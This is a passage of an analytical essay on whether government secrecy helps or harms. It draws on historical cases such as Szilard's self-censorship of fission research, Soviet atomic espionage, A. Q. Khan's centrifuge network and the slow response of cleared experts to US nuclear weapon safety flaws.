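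This account rests only on Ellsberg's recollection of a speech he had thought through beforehand, though he said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. Some of the behaviour is reasonable, because an adviser who lacks a crucial fact may well give bad advice. But an official who stops listening to a scholar of Vietnamese villages also loses the scholar's knowledge of villages, which may be unrelated to the secrets. In the reviewer model, ignoring outsiders has the same effect as not having them.

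### Bohr's open world

Secrecy between countries can lead each to misjudge what the other is doing. Bohr worried about this before the first atomic bomb existed. The British government told him about the Allied bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of a memorandum he wrote for President Roosevelt in July 1944. In it, he warned that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the weapon unless countries agreed in time on how to control it.

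Countries that feared a secret arms race could trust an agreement to prevent one only if they could check on one another. In March 1945 Bohr wrote that such checks would require universal access to scientific discoveries and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He wanted the Americans and British to raise the matter with their allies early, because an offer made after the bomb was ready might look like coercion.

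Niels Bohr failed to persuade Roosevelt or Churchill. In 1948 he tried again, suggesting to the US Secretary of State that the United States offer mutual openness to all other countries. He wrote that the barriers between countries had by then led to "distortion of facts and motives" and growing suspicion.

Bohr's plan depended on the Soviet Union opening up too, whereas Kantrowitz thought the United States would gain from more openness even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and put his hopes in early and friendly consultation with a wartime ally. Nobody can know whether that would have worked. Between 1986 and 1989, though, the Soviet government did open parts of its nuclear weapons and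 missile defence programmes to foreign scrutiny, partly on the initiative of the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits this opening with helping to end the Cold War arms race.

### Does answering to critics improve decisions?

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues for openness well beyond weapons. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, he blames much of history's misrule on leaders who deceived themselves and ignored warnings. He calls criticism "the best antidote to error" because people are poor at catching their own mistakes, while their adversaries eagerly point them out. He wants citizens to be able to see what officials and companies do as easily as officials and companies can see what citizens do.

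The security analyst Bruce Schneier objected that equal access to information would not make people equal, because information is worth more to those who already have power. Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy increases the same advantage. This is a fair answer about government files, but a poor argument for publishing a dangerous method, because outsiders could use the method as well as criticise it.

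Psychologists have tested whether people reason better when they have to justify themselves, typically by comparing participants who are told they must explain a judgment with participants who are not. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in 1999 and found that only specific kinds of accountability make people more careful and self-critical. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms do not improve judgment. Accountability helps if people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

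Without those conditions, accountability can make thinking worse. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 experiment, found that people who knew their audience's opinion tended to shift towards it. People who had already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

An engineer in a secret project mostly answers to superiors whose opinions are already known, and the experiments suggest that this encourages agreement. But public inquiries usually begin after officials have committed themselves, so they may lead the officials to defend a mistake even harder. This is a problem for Brin if he expects criticism to make leaders wiser, but less so if he expects critics to find the mistakes that leaders refuse to see, since an outsider can spot a flaw whatever the designer thinks of it. The best time for outside review would be early, before anyone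 has a reputation to protect.

### What wartime secrecy did to invention

Secret projects do not publish their mistakes, so direct evidence is scarce. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross (2022) measured a related loss, the later work that never happens because people cannot build on hidden inventions. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered applicants to keep about 11,200 inventions secret, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. It lifted nearly all the orders at once on November 30, 1945. A secret invention from 1940 or 1941 therefore waited about two and a half years longer than usual for its patent, while one from 1945 waited barely longer than usual.

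Gross used this accident of timing to test whether longer secrecy meant fewer later citations, comparing secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and year. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, relative to open patents of the same age. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern. Neither did government contractors' secret patents, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

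Sales suffered too, at least at one company. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical firm Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. In 1944 and 1946, about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

However, the secrecy did keep information from spreading. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. A government considering such a policy therefore has a benefit to weigh against the lost inventions. Gross's results do not cover the atomic bomb, because he left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer.

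They also bear on Kantrowitz's claim about time. The missing citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. This suggests that other inventors caught up once they could see the work. But firms that had received many secrecy orders were still avoiding the affected fields in 1960, especially small firms without a government customer.

### When hiding helps a new idea

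Kantrowitz thought secrecy keeps new ideas from being tested. Joseph and Poznansky argue that it can have the opposite effect by letting a researcher test an idea that a manager would refuse to approve. In their model, whichever of the two authorises a step suffers all the political damage it causes, such as blame for waste or scandal, and the other suffers only a fraction. The manager of an open agency has to authorise even the first tests. In a secret agency, the researcher can run them without asking and go to the manager only if the results are good.

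In an invented example, the tests have a one-in-five chance of success and carry a political penalty of 5. A success is worth 50 to both people, and using the invention carries a political penalty of 30. An open manager expects 0.2 × (50 − 30) = 4 from the tests, which is less than 5, and rejects them. If whoever did not authorise a step bears a fifth of its penalty, the researcher expects 0.2 × (50 − 6) = 8.8 from the same tests, which is more than 5, and goes ahead.

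The manager is better off not knowing the details, because a manager who learns them has to stop the tests and gains nothing. Without asking, the manager loses only 1 from the tests and still expects to gain 4. Not knowing is better even if checking is free and the manager and researcher want the same thing.

Joseph and Poznansky apply the model to CORONA, the first US reconnaissance satellite. The head of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, banned even mock-ups without his approval and would not fund serious development. Members of the team then planned to cancel the project in public and restart it covertly under the CIA, whose director could spend money without explaining it. The Air Force project had already been classified, but the CIA could also keep it secret from superiors and Congress. The case is only moderately good evidence, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed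 officials' minds about satellites before CORONA won approval.

Their other case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, set aside $300,000, free of financial controls, for a team under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. The team gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, an Army employee named Frank Olson, fell to his death from a hotel window within weeks. Internal investigators found that the staff had neglected normal precautions, but did not examine the rest of the programme. Dulles wrote Gottlieb a critical letter, and the experiments continued.

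After nearly a decade, Gottlieb himself concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. MKULTRA was therefore an error by the CIA's own aims as well as an abuse. A Senate committee later thought the project might have ended in 1957 if the agency's inspector general at the time had known about it. The model counts only costs to officials, so it includes the suffering of the people Gottlieb drugged only if that suffering troubles someone at the agency or gets someone into trouble.

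Secrecy seems to have been more useful for starting tests than for stopping them. Joseph and Poznansky also see openness as an advantage in the later stages of a project. A small fund that researchers could spend without a manager's approval might protect odd ideas about as well as secrecy does, and outsiders could still review the results.

### Does the damage keep growing?

Many private companies develop products in secret and do very well, which complicates Kantrowitz's case against secrecy. Part of the explanation is that a company's secrecy usually ends when the product goes on sale, and customers and competitors then find its faults. Kantrowitz was worried about work that escapes both public scrutiny and the market, such as a secret weapon that may not be used in war for decades. The success of private firms suggests that secrecy does much less harm when a hard test is coming soon.

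His claim that the damage grows is harder to defend. Secrecy could instead do the same amount of damage each year, which would justify a different policy. Suppose a secret programme gives a country 10 units of advantage a year. If secrecy removes 4 units every year, the programme is worth keeping secret indefinitely. If it removes 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, secrecy brings no net gain in the tenth year, and by the end of the nineteenth the total losses equal the total gains.

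The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has worked in secret for decades without clearly getting worse, and so have many defence contractors. This is some evidence, though not strong, that secrecy doesn't inevitably make an organisation decline. Larger budgets could have hidden a decline. Outsiders also hear more about old successes than recent failures, so an organisation could keep a good reputation long after secrecy had stopped helping it.

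A government that can't tell whether the harm from secrecy is growing can at least make secrecy expire unless someone argues for keeping it. Congress did this for patents in 1951. Under that law, a secrecy order lasts one year, the agency that asked for it must seek any renewal, and the inventor can appeal.

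## Did secrecy stop nuclear weapons from spreading?

Nuclear secrets can be worth keeping even if they are sure to leak eventually, because a few years without a nuclear rival might let a country win a war or settle a treaty. This is the most practical argument for nuclear secrecy. Historians can test it because they know roughly when each rival started work on a bomb, what it learned from others and when it first exploded one.

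### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard wanted to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret before anyone knew how to start one. In 1934 he patented the idea, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. A chain reaction requires a process in which one neutron, a particle from an atom's nucleus, releases more than one. In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible.

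Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" By mid-March, experiments by both men had shown that fission releases neutrons. Fermi still considered publication a matter of scientific morality, but he accepted a majority decision to delay it and asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends then won support from physicists in the United States and Britain, and from Niels Bohr. Under their plan, laboratories in friendly countries would exchange manuscripts privately, and journals would record when each paper arrived so that nobody lost credit.

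The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing the same experiments. Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and feared losing funds if a rival published first. A news service had also wrongly reported that Americans had already announced his result. He refused, and on April 22, 1939 *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research began in both countries. Like the landowner who released rabbits in Australia, Joliot could act alone, so the plan failed even though everyone else had agreed to it.

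Szilard tried again in 1940, when Europe was at war. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back another, which explained how a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process without realizing it was relevant to bombs. Protests against their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled American publication on the subject, with no government involvement.

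Turner's silence may have achieved little. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reports that German scientists thought of the plutonium route in July 1940, about two months after the Americans. The Berkeley paper contained a strong hint, but Soviet scientists noticed it only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

### The graphite that Germany gave up

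The best-known success credited to Szilard concerns graphite. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish.

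In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption. Germany abandoned graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reworked the wartime measurements in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reached a different conclusion. The table gives their figures in millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. Lower figures are better for a reactor, and a German physicist had calculated that one could work only if carbon's figure was below about 7.8.

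| Material | Source of the figure | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon | Bothe, 1941 | 7.5 |
| Pure carbon | Manhattan Project, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Pure carbon | Modern calculation | 3.2 |
| German graphite used by Bothe | Wartime data, corrected | 7.7 |
| Best American graphite | Wartime data, corrected | 4.1 |

Fermi's 1940 figure was almost right, but probably by luck, since his method had errors and he got a worse answer in 1942. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He burned a sample to measure its impurities, but much of the boron escaped with the smoke. Fermi had run the same test two weeks earlier and couldn't account for his missing boron either. The Americans solved the problem in the winter of 1941–42, when they found an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania.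 Germany had nothing like it and needed its coke for steel. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible.

If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's figure could have led German physicists to look for purer graphite, but they would still have had to obtain it. German secrecy may have misled Bothe as much as American secrecy did. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, detected the boron within months, but the army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis and Bothe apparently never learned of the finding directly. The American finding was also less secret than Szilard supposed. Soviet physicists published graphite's merits as a moderator in 1940, as Ord notes, but the countries that could have used the result seem to have missed it.

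Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to the summary of her conclusions in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. She concluded that Szilard's later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project, though perhaps to little effect, because that project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Her study predates the new work on graphite, which is a reason to think the effect was even smaller.

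The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered more for the institutions it left behind. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the physicists' own censorship grew into civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, into military secrecy. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

### What the silence gave away

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission. He inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. In November Stalin questioned four leading scientists and decided to start a project.

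The evidence that American censorship started the Soviet bomb project is thin. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) cites a veteran of the project, Igor Golovin, who believed only that the letter may have played some role. A Soviet agent in London had sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret bomb study in September 1941. Before that, in February 1941, another physicist, V.A. Maslov, had asked the defence commissar to pursue military uses of uranium. His request, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), relied on recent papers, most of them from abroad. Open publication had therefore already alerted Soviet scientists, and its sudden end confirmed what some of them suspected.

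The Americans made a similar mistake with the Smyth Report, their official account of the bomb project. The first release contained a sentence about a problem that can stall a reactor, but the censors cut it from the second. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

### Kept from Congress, known in Moscow

At its peak in 1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. *Loose Talk*, Steven Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon. General Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been officially told. The rest were not told, partly for fear that they would think the project a waste and cut off its funding. Harry Truman learned of it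 only when he became president in April 1945. That July he told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon, and Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew.

Stalin's best-placed source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. Fuchs gave Soviet agents detailed documents on the implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two American designs. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets, according to Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data. Hall told them about the same bomb and the purification of plutonium. Neither man knew the whole project, but the Soviet Union had other sources, and one Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages. As late as 2019, historians identified another spy at the project, Oscar Seborer (The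 Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

The secrecy therefore worked better against American legislators, who could have held the project accountable, than against the Soviet government. It did seem to work against Germany and Japan, although neither is known to have spied on the project very effectively.

### How much time did the spies save?

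The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Decades later, Flerov said the spies had saved one or two years at most, in an interview quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Dean had reason to make the loss sound serious and Flerov had reason to play it down, so their agreement makes the estimate somewhat more credible. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs goes much further, calling the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration.

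If these estimates are right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb until 1950 or 1951. But a stolen secret saves time only if it shortens the work that is holding the project up. Suppose a country needs five years to make enough plutonium and two years to design a bomb, and works on both at once. It will have a bomb after five years. Stolen plans that cut the design work to one year wouldn't change that, but advice that cut the plutonium work to four years would save a year.

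A shortage of plutonium seems to have held up the Soviet project. Its first reactor started on December 25, 1946. Pais repeats a story from Golovin that in 1949 the project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, showed Stalin the plutonium for the first bomb. Stalin asked how many more charges there were, and Kurchatov answered that this was all the plutonium they had. If plutonium was the constraint, Fuchs's drawings of 1945 may have saved less time than their detail suggests.

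Information about how to make plutonium was probably worth more. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, puts the total saving at two years, mainly because spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943 and the Soviet Union might otherwise have learned of it from the Smyth Report in August 1945. Even this may be too high. The Soviet effort was tiny until the war in Europe ended, so learning about plutonium two years early did not bring its production forward by as much. For comparison, Kurchatov thought uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the first reactor by about a year.

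British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb. Britain still did not test one until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The scientists' knowledge did not make up for their government having less money and treating the work as less urgent.

Some stolen secrets were misleading. Fuchs had left Los Alamos before American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb, and nearly every important assumption he knew of turned out to be wrong. Hans Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on this information "must have led to the same failure", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Oppenheimer told Pais he hoped Fuchs had passed on everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb.

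The United States itself revealed one of its most valuable secrets when it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Until then, no government could be sure that an atomic bomb would work at a price it could afford. The attack removed that doubt for every government, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

### Could outsiders work it out?

By the 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next to get the bomb. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection secrecy still gave. It asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information alone. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden joined after Pipkorn left. They described in writing any test whose outcome they wanted to know, and experts at the laboratory sent back a result. By 1967 Dobson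 and Selden had a design that the laboratory judged credible. Their work was classified as Restricted Data, even though they had seen no secrets.

The Nth Country Experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a bomb design from a government with a few good physicists. It is weaker evidence about amateurs, because the participants had excellent training, knew that the problem had a solution, and got answers from experts that spared them much expensive testing. They also built nothing and did not have to obtain plutonium or uranium. In the mid-1970s John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, became famous for his bomb design. According to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, Bethe looked at the design and dismissed it as worthless.

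In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and no security clearance. He drew on publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate over nuclear arms. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of where he had found the information. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication because he reasoned that a mistaken ban would take away some freedom of the press, but mistakenly allowing the article could contribute to a nuclear war.

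While the case went on, a researcher found a report containing similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, that included much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

By suing, the government showed readers that Morland had found something it wanted kept secret. The Atomic Energy Commission had faced this problem since the 1940s, when physicists outside the weapons programme began to write about the bomb. According to Shapin, any cut the Commission asked for would confirm that the passage was sensitive, so its standard answer became "no comment". But Morland explained a principle and did not supply working plans, and no public evidence connects his article with any country's hydrogen bomb. The case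 gives more reason to avoid trying to suppress such articles than to think that every remaining secret is worthless.

### A. Q. Khan's private market

Secrets about making bomb material have proved more valuable than secrets about the bomb itself. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it took much of the Manhattan Project's budget. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, later separated it far more efficiently, in plants that were cheaper and easier to hide. Centrifuges also make fuel for power stations, so governments wanted both to sell the technology and to restrict it.

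Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, carried the design of a good modern centrifuge out of the Soviet Union in his head. He had developed it there with almost no earlier knowledge of the subject. Bernstein recounts that after Zippe's release in 1956, he attended a meeting in the Netherlands, saw that his design was better than anything on display, and joined the Western industry.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took the technology further. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He had only limited clearance, but his colleagues let him translate secret centrifuge documents. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of suppliers. The next year he began running a secret enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad. To hide its purchases from foreign governments, Pakistan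 gave him unusual freedom over money, buying and security, with very little auditing. Khan built a network of front companies and middlemen that could get around export controls.

From the late 1980s that network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without official approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him at once, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. Khan later took back parts of the confession and said the army had known.

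If Khan acted alone, the secrecy that protected Pakistan's programme also hid his sales from the government that was paying for it. If senior officers approved the sales, it hid their involvement from anyone who might have objected. Either way, a small group that nobody effectively audited spread a secret technology to other countries. Defenders of secrecy are right that Khan got started because the Dutch guarded their secrets badly, and that Pakistan's enrichment programme would have taken longer without those secrets. The remedy would have been tighter secrecy in Amsterdam, along with more scrutiny of Pakistan's programme at Kahuta.

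### Why so few countries have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Secrecy can't be the main reason, because many countries without them could make them. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all have enrichment plants and plenty of physicists. South Africa even built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Cost and material explain part of it. Ord estimates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that enriched uranium and produced plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos. He warns that spending understates the scientists' share of the difficulty, since there were few of them to hire. Enrichment plants and reactors are also harder to hide than drawings. Controlling ore has not worked as well. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but poorer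 ore is too common for anyone to control.

Politics explains much of the rest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and accepts international inspections of its nuclear material, though inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Germany and Japan also rely on American protection, which gives them less reason to want their own bomb. In the late 1960s, governments could even present sharing centrifuge work with West Germany as a way to keep it from developing a bomb alone. In that case, wider access to the technology came with more restraint on its use.

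Wellerstein concludes that controlling sensitive information has done less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than diplomacy, treaties and export controls on hard-to-make components. In remarks that Shapin quotes, he called nuclear secrecy "security theatre" at best and said that ending all of it tomorrow would not make the world measurably more dangerous. Bernstein similarly says that the information needed for a weapon has long been in circulation, and that the way to control weapons is to control the production of their material.

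The first of these conclusions fits the evidence, but the claim about ending all secrecy goes too far. Khan's stolen designs helped Pakistan with the hardest part of the job, and publishing the best centrifuge drawings would help the next buyer in the same way. Secrecy about weapon designs may also still hinder a small group that has stolen plutonium but has nobody like Dobson or Selden to help. A government should guard plutonium and enriched uranium most closely, then the machines that make them and the drawings for those machines. The general physics of the bomb, which the 1946 Act covered broadly, should be among its lowest priorities.

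## Did the cleared experts find their own mistakes?

Secrecy can keep a thief from learning how to build a bomb, but whether a bomb goes off in a plane crash depends on the people who design and handle it. For most of the Cold War, very few others could check their work. Historians can now check some of it for the United States, because researchers have obtained many of the accident reports through freedom-of-information law.

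Designers of nuclear weapons have to make sure that a weapon always explodes when someone with authority orders it to, and never explodes otherwise. This "always/never problem" is hard because most safety measures make a weapon slightly less reliable in war. Suppose a bomb has one arming switch that works 99% of the time when the crew wants it to, and closes by accident in 1% of crashes. With three such switches in a row, only one crash in a million would arm the bomb, provided that the switches fail independently. But all three now have to work in wartime, so the bomb is a dud about 3% of the time.

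Early US bombs avoided most of this problem because crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until they needed it. In the late 1950s the armed forces began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core built in and were ready at once. At a 1958 briefing documented in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), an officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

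A few months later, experts at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the arming and firing systems of US nuclear weapons, wrote in a secret study that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carl Carlson, the young physicist who apparently drafted the study, had struggled to get accident data from the armed services. He asked the Pentagon to report every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories designed the weapons.

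### Two bombs over North Carolina

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each had a yield of about 4 megatons, some 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Five of the eight crew members survived.

The breakup of the plane pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, much as a crew would have done before an attack. Its generator started, its parachute opened and its battery came on. One switch, which the crew controlled from inside the plane, was still set to "safe", and the bomb landed nearly intact without exploding. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the bomb never built up the voltage it needed. Hitting the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts inside.

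Investigators from Sandia worked most of this out within weeks. They noted that the switch on the first bomb had worked, and they urged the Air Force to speed up a change removing the cords that had pulled out the pins. Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, was less reassured when he reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, and that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he titled his analysis "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". He concluded that this model was not safe enough for airborne alert.

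The cleared experts found the fault quickly, but the flights went on. The Pentagon stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert only in 1968, after further crashes in Spain and Greenland (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). It waited mainly because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, as commanders feared a surprise attack that would destroy bombers on the ground. Secrecy also made the policy easier to keep. The public did not see Jones's analysis until 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it, and in the meantime the government repeatedly denied that safety flaws put American lives at risk (South China Morning Post).

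### Locks for the weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war, but the law required American troops to keep custody of them until war began. Late that year five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries. Representative Chet Holifield then wrote to President Kennedy for the committee, calling the custody "fictional" and warning of accidental or unauthorised explosions (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). He also complained that the Defense Department had not given the committee information that the law required.

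At a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield recalled that the visitors had worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, had seen something like an electronic lock at Sandia and suggested one whose code Americans would hold. Stevens (2001), a retired Sandia engineer, explains in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history of weapon safety, that a colleague had invented a coded switch for demolition charges. These charges don't fly, so they couldn't use the devices available for other weapons, which sensed the motion of flight before arming.

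The lock became known as a permissive action link. A switch inside the weapon keeps the arming circuit open until someone sends the right series of electrical pulses from outside. Anyone who seizes the weapon without the code cannot arm it in the normal way. The lock does not protect against a fire or crash, and Sandia's engineers insisted on keeping its parts separate from the parts that do.

Many officers disliked the idea of a lock. They had its name changed from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". Some of the high-level committees that studied it thought that guarding the weapons well would be enough. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee that a war might destroy the headquarters that held the codes and leave American troops with weapons they could not use. Holifield's committee partly agreed and objected to putting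 locks on weapons that only US forces held.

In June 1962 Kennedy nevertheless ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) describes the crash programme his science adviser drew up, and Congress supplied about $23 million. The order came eighteen months after the inspection, which is fast for a new military technology, so neither money nor secrecy seems to have delayed it much.

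The case is good evidence for outside inspection but weaker evidence for publicity. The inspectors were politicians who had clearances, scientific advisers and a legal right to visit, and Holifield was proud that they had told the press nothing. But the press did play some part earlier. Ramey recounts in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a New York newspaper reported on a closed session of the committee in February 1960, which led Eisenhower to discuss the custody problem in public that same morning.

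### Sixteen years to ground a missile

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set safety limits. The chance of a nuclear explosion before launch was to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million for each accident.

By 1972, Sandia had a design that could meet the second limit. It encloses the parts that detonate the weapon in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two "strong links", switches that stay open in an accident. One closes when it receives a unique signal from the crew, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. Each fails less than once in a thousand accidents, so both fail together less than once in a million if their failures are independent. A "weak link" inside the barrier, such as a capacitor that the weapon needs to detonate,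 is built to fail in a fire before the strong links do.

Thousands of older weapons lacked this system. Late in 1973 Robert Peurifoy, who had just taken charge of weapon development at Sandia, concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk and proposed refitting them. According to Stevens, two of Sandia's vice presidents opposed the plan in February 1974, arguing that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research. They also objected that asking for the repairs would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, an example of what Kantrowitz called "cherished error."

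Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, went ahead anyway. In November 1974 Fowler wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that seven types of weapon needed to be refitted or retired, and that until then aircraft should carry them on alert only when national security absolutely required it. The Pentagon and the Commission responded mostly by asking for more studies. When two senior officials visited Sandia, engineers showed them burned and crushed weapon parts in a presentation later called the "Burned-Board Briefing". The officials reacted angrily. One of them, Donald Cotter, had helped to develop the coded locks when he worked at Sandia.

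The studies identified four types of weapon that needed urgent review. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, and new bombs came with the new system. But a safer bomb could lose some of its safety in service. The first model with the system went to Europe on ageing F-4 fighters, which could not send in flight the unique signal that operated one of the bomb's two strong links. The Air Force chose to bypass that link on the ground, so bombs on alert had only the other one working.

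The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers kept on alert by the runway. An engine fire during a drill, or a crash by another plane, might scatter the warhead's plutonium or even set off a nuclear explosion. In 1988 Peurifoy invited the government's Nuclear Weapons Council to hear about the danger and got no reply. The next year Sandia's president signed a warning, but he softened it and sent it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had proposed, and he got no reply either.

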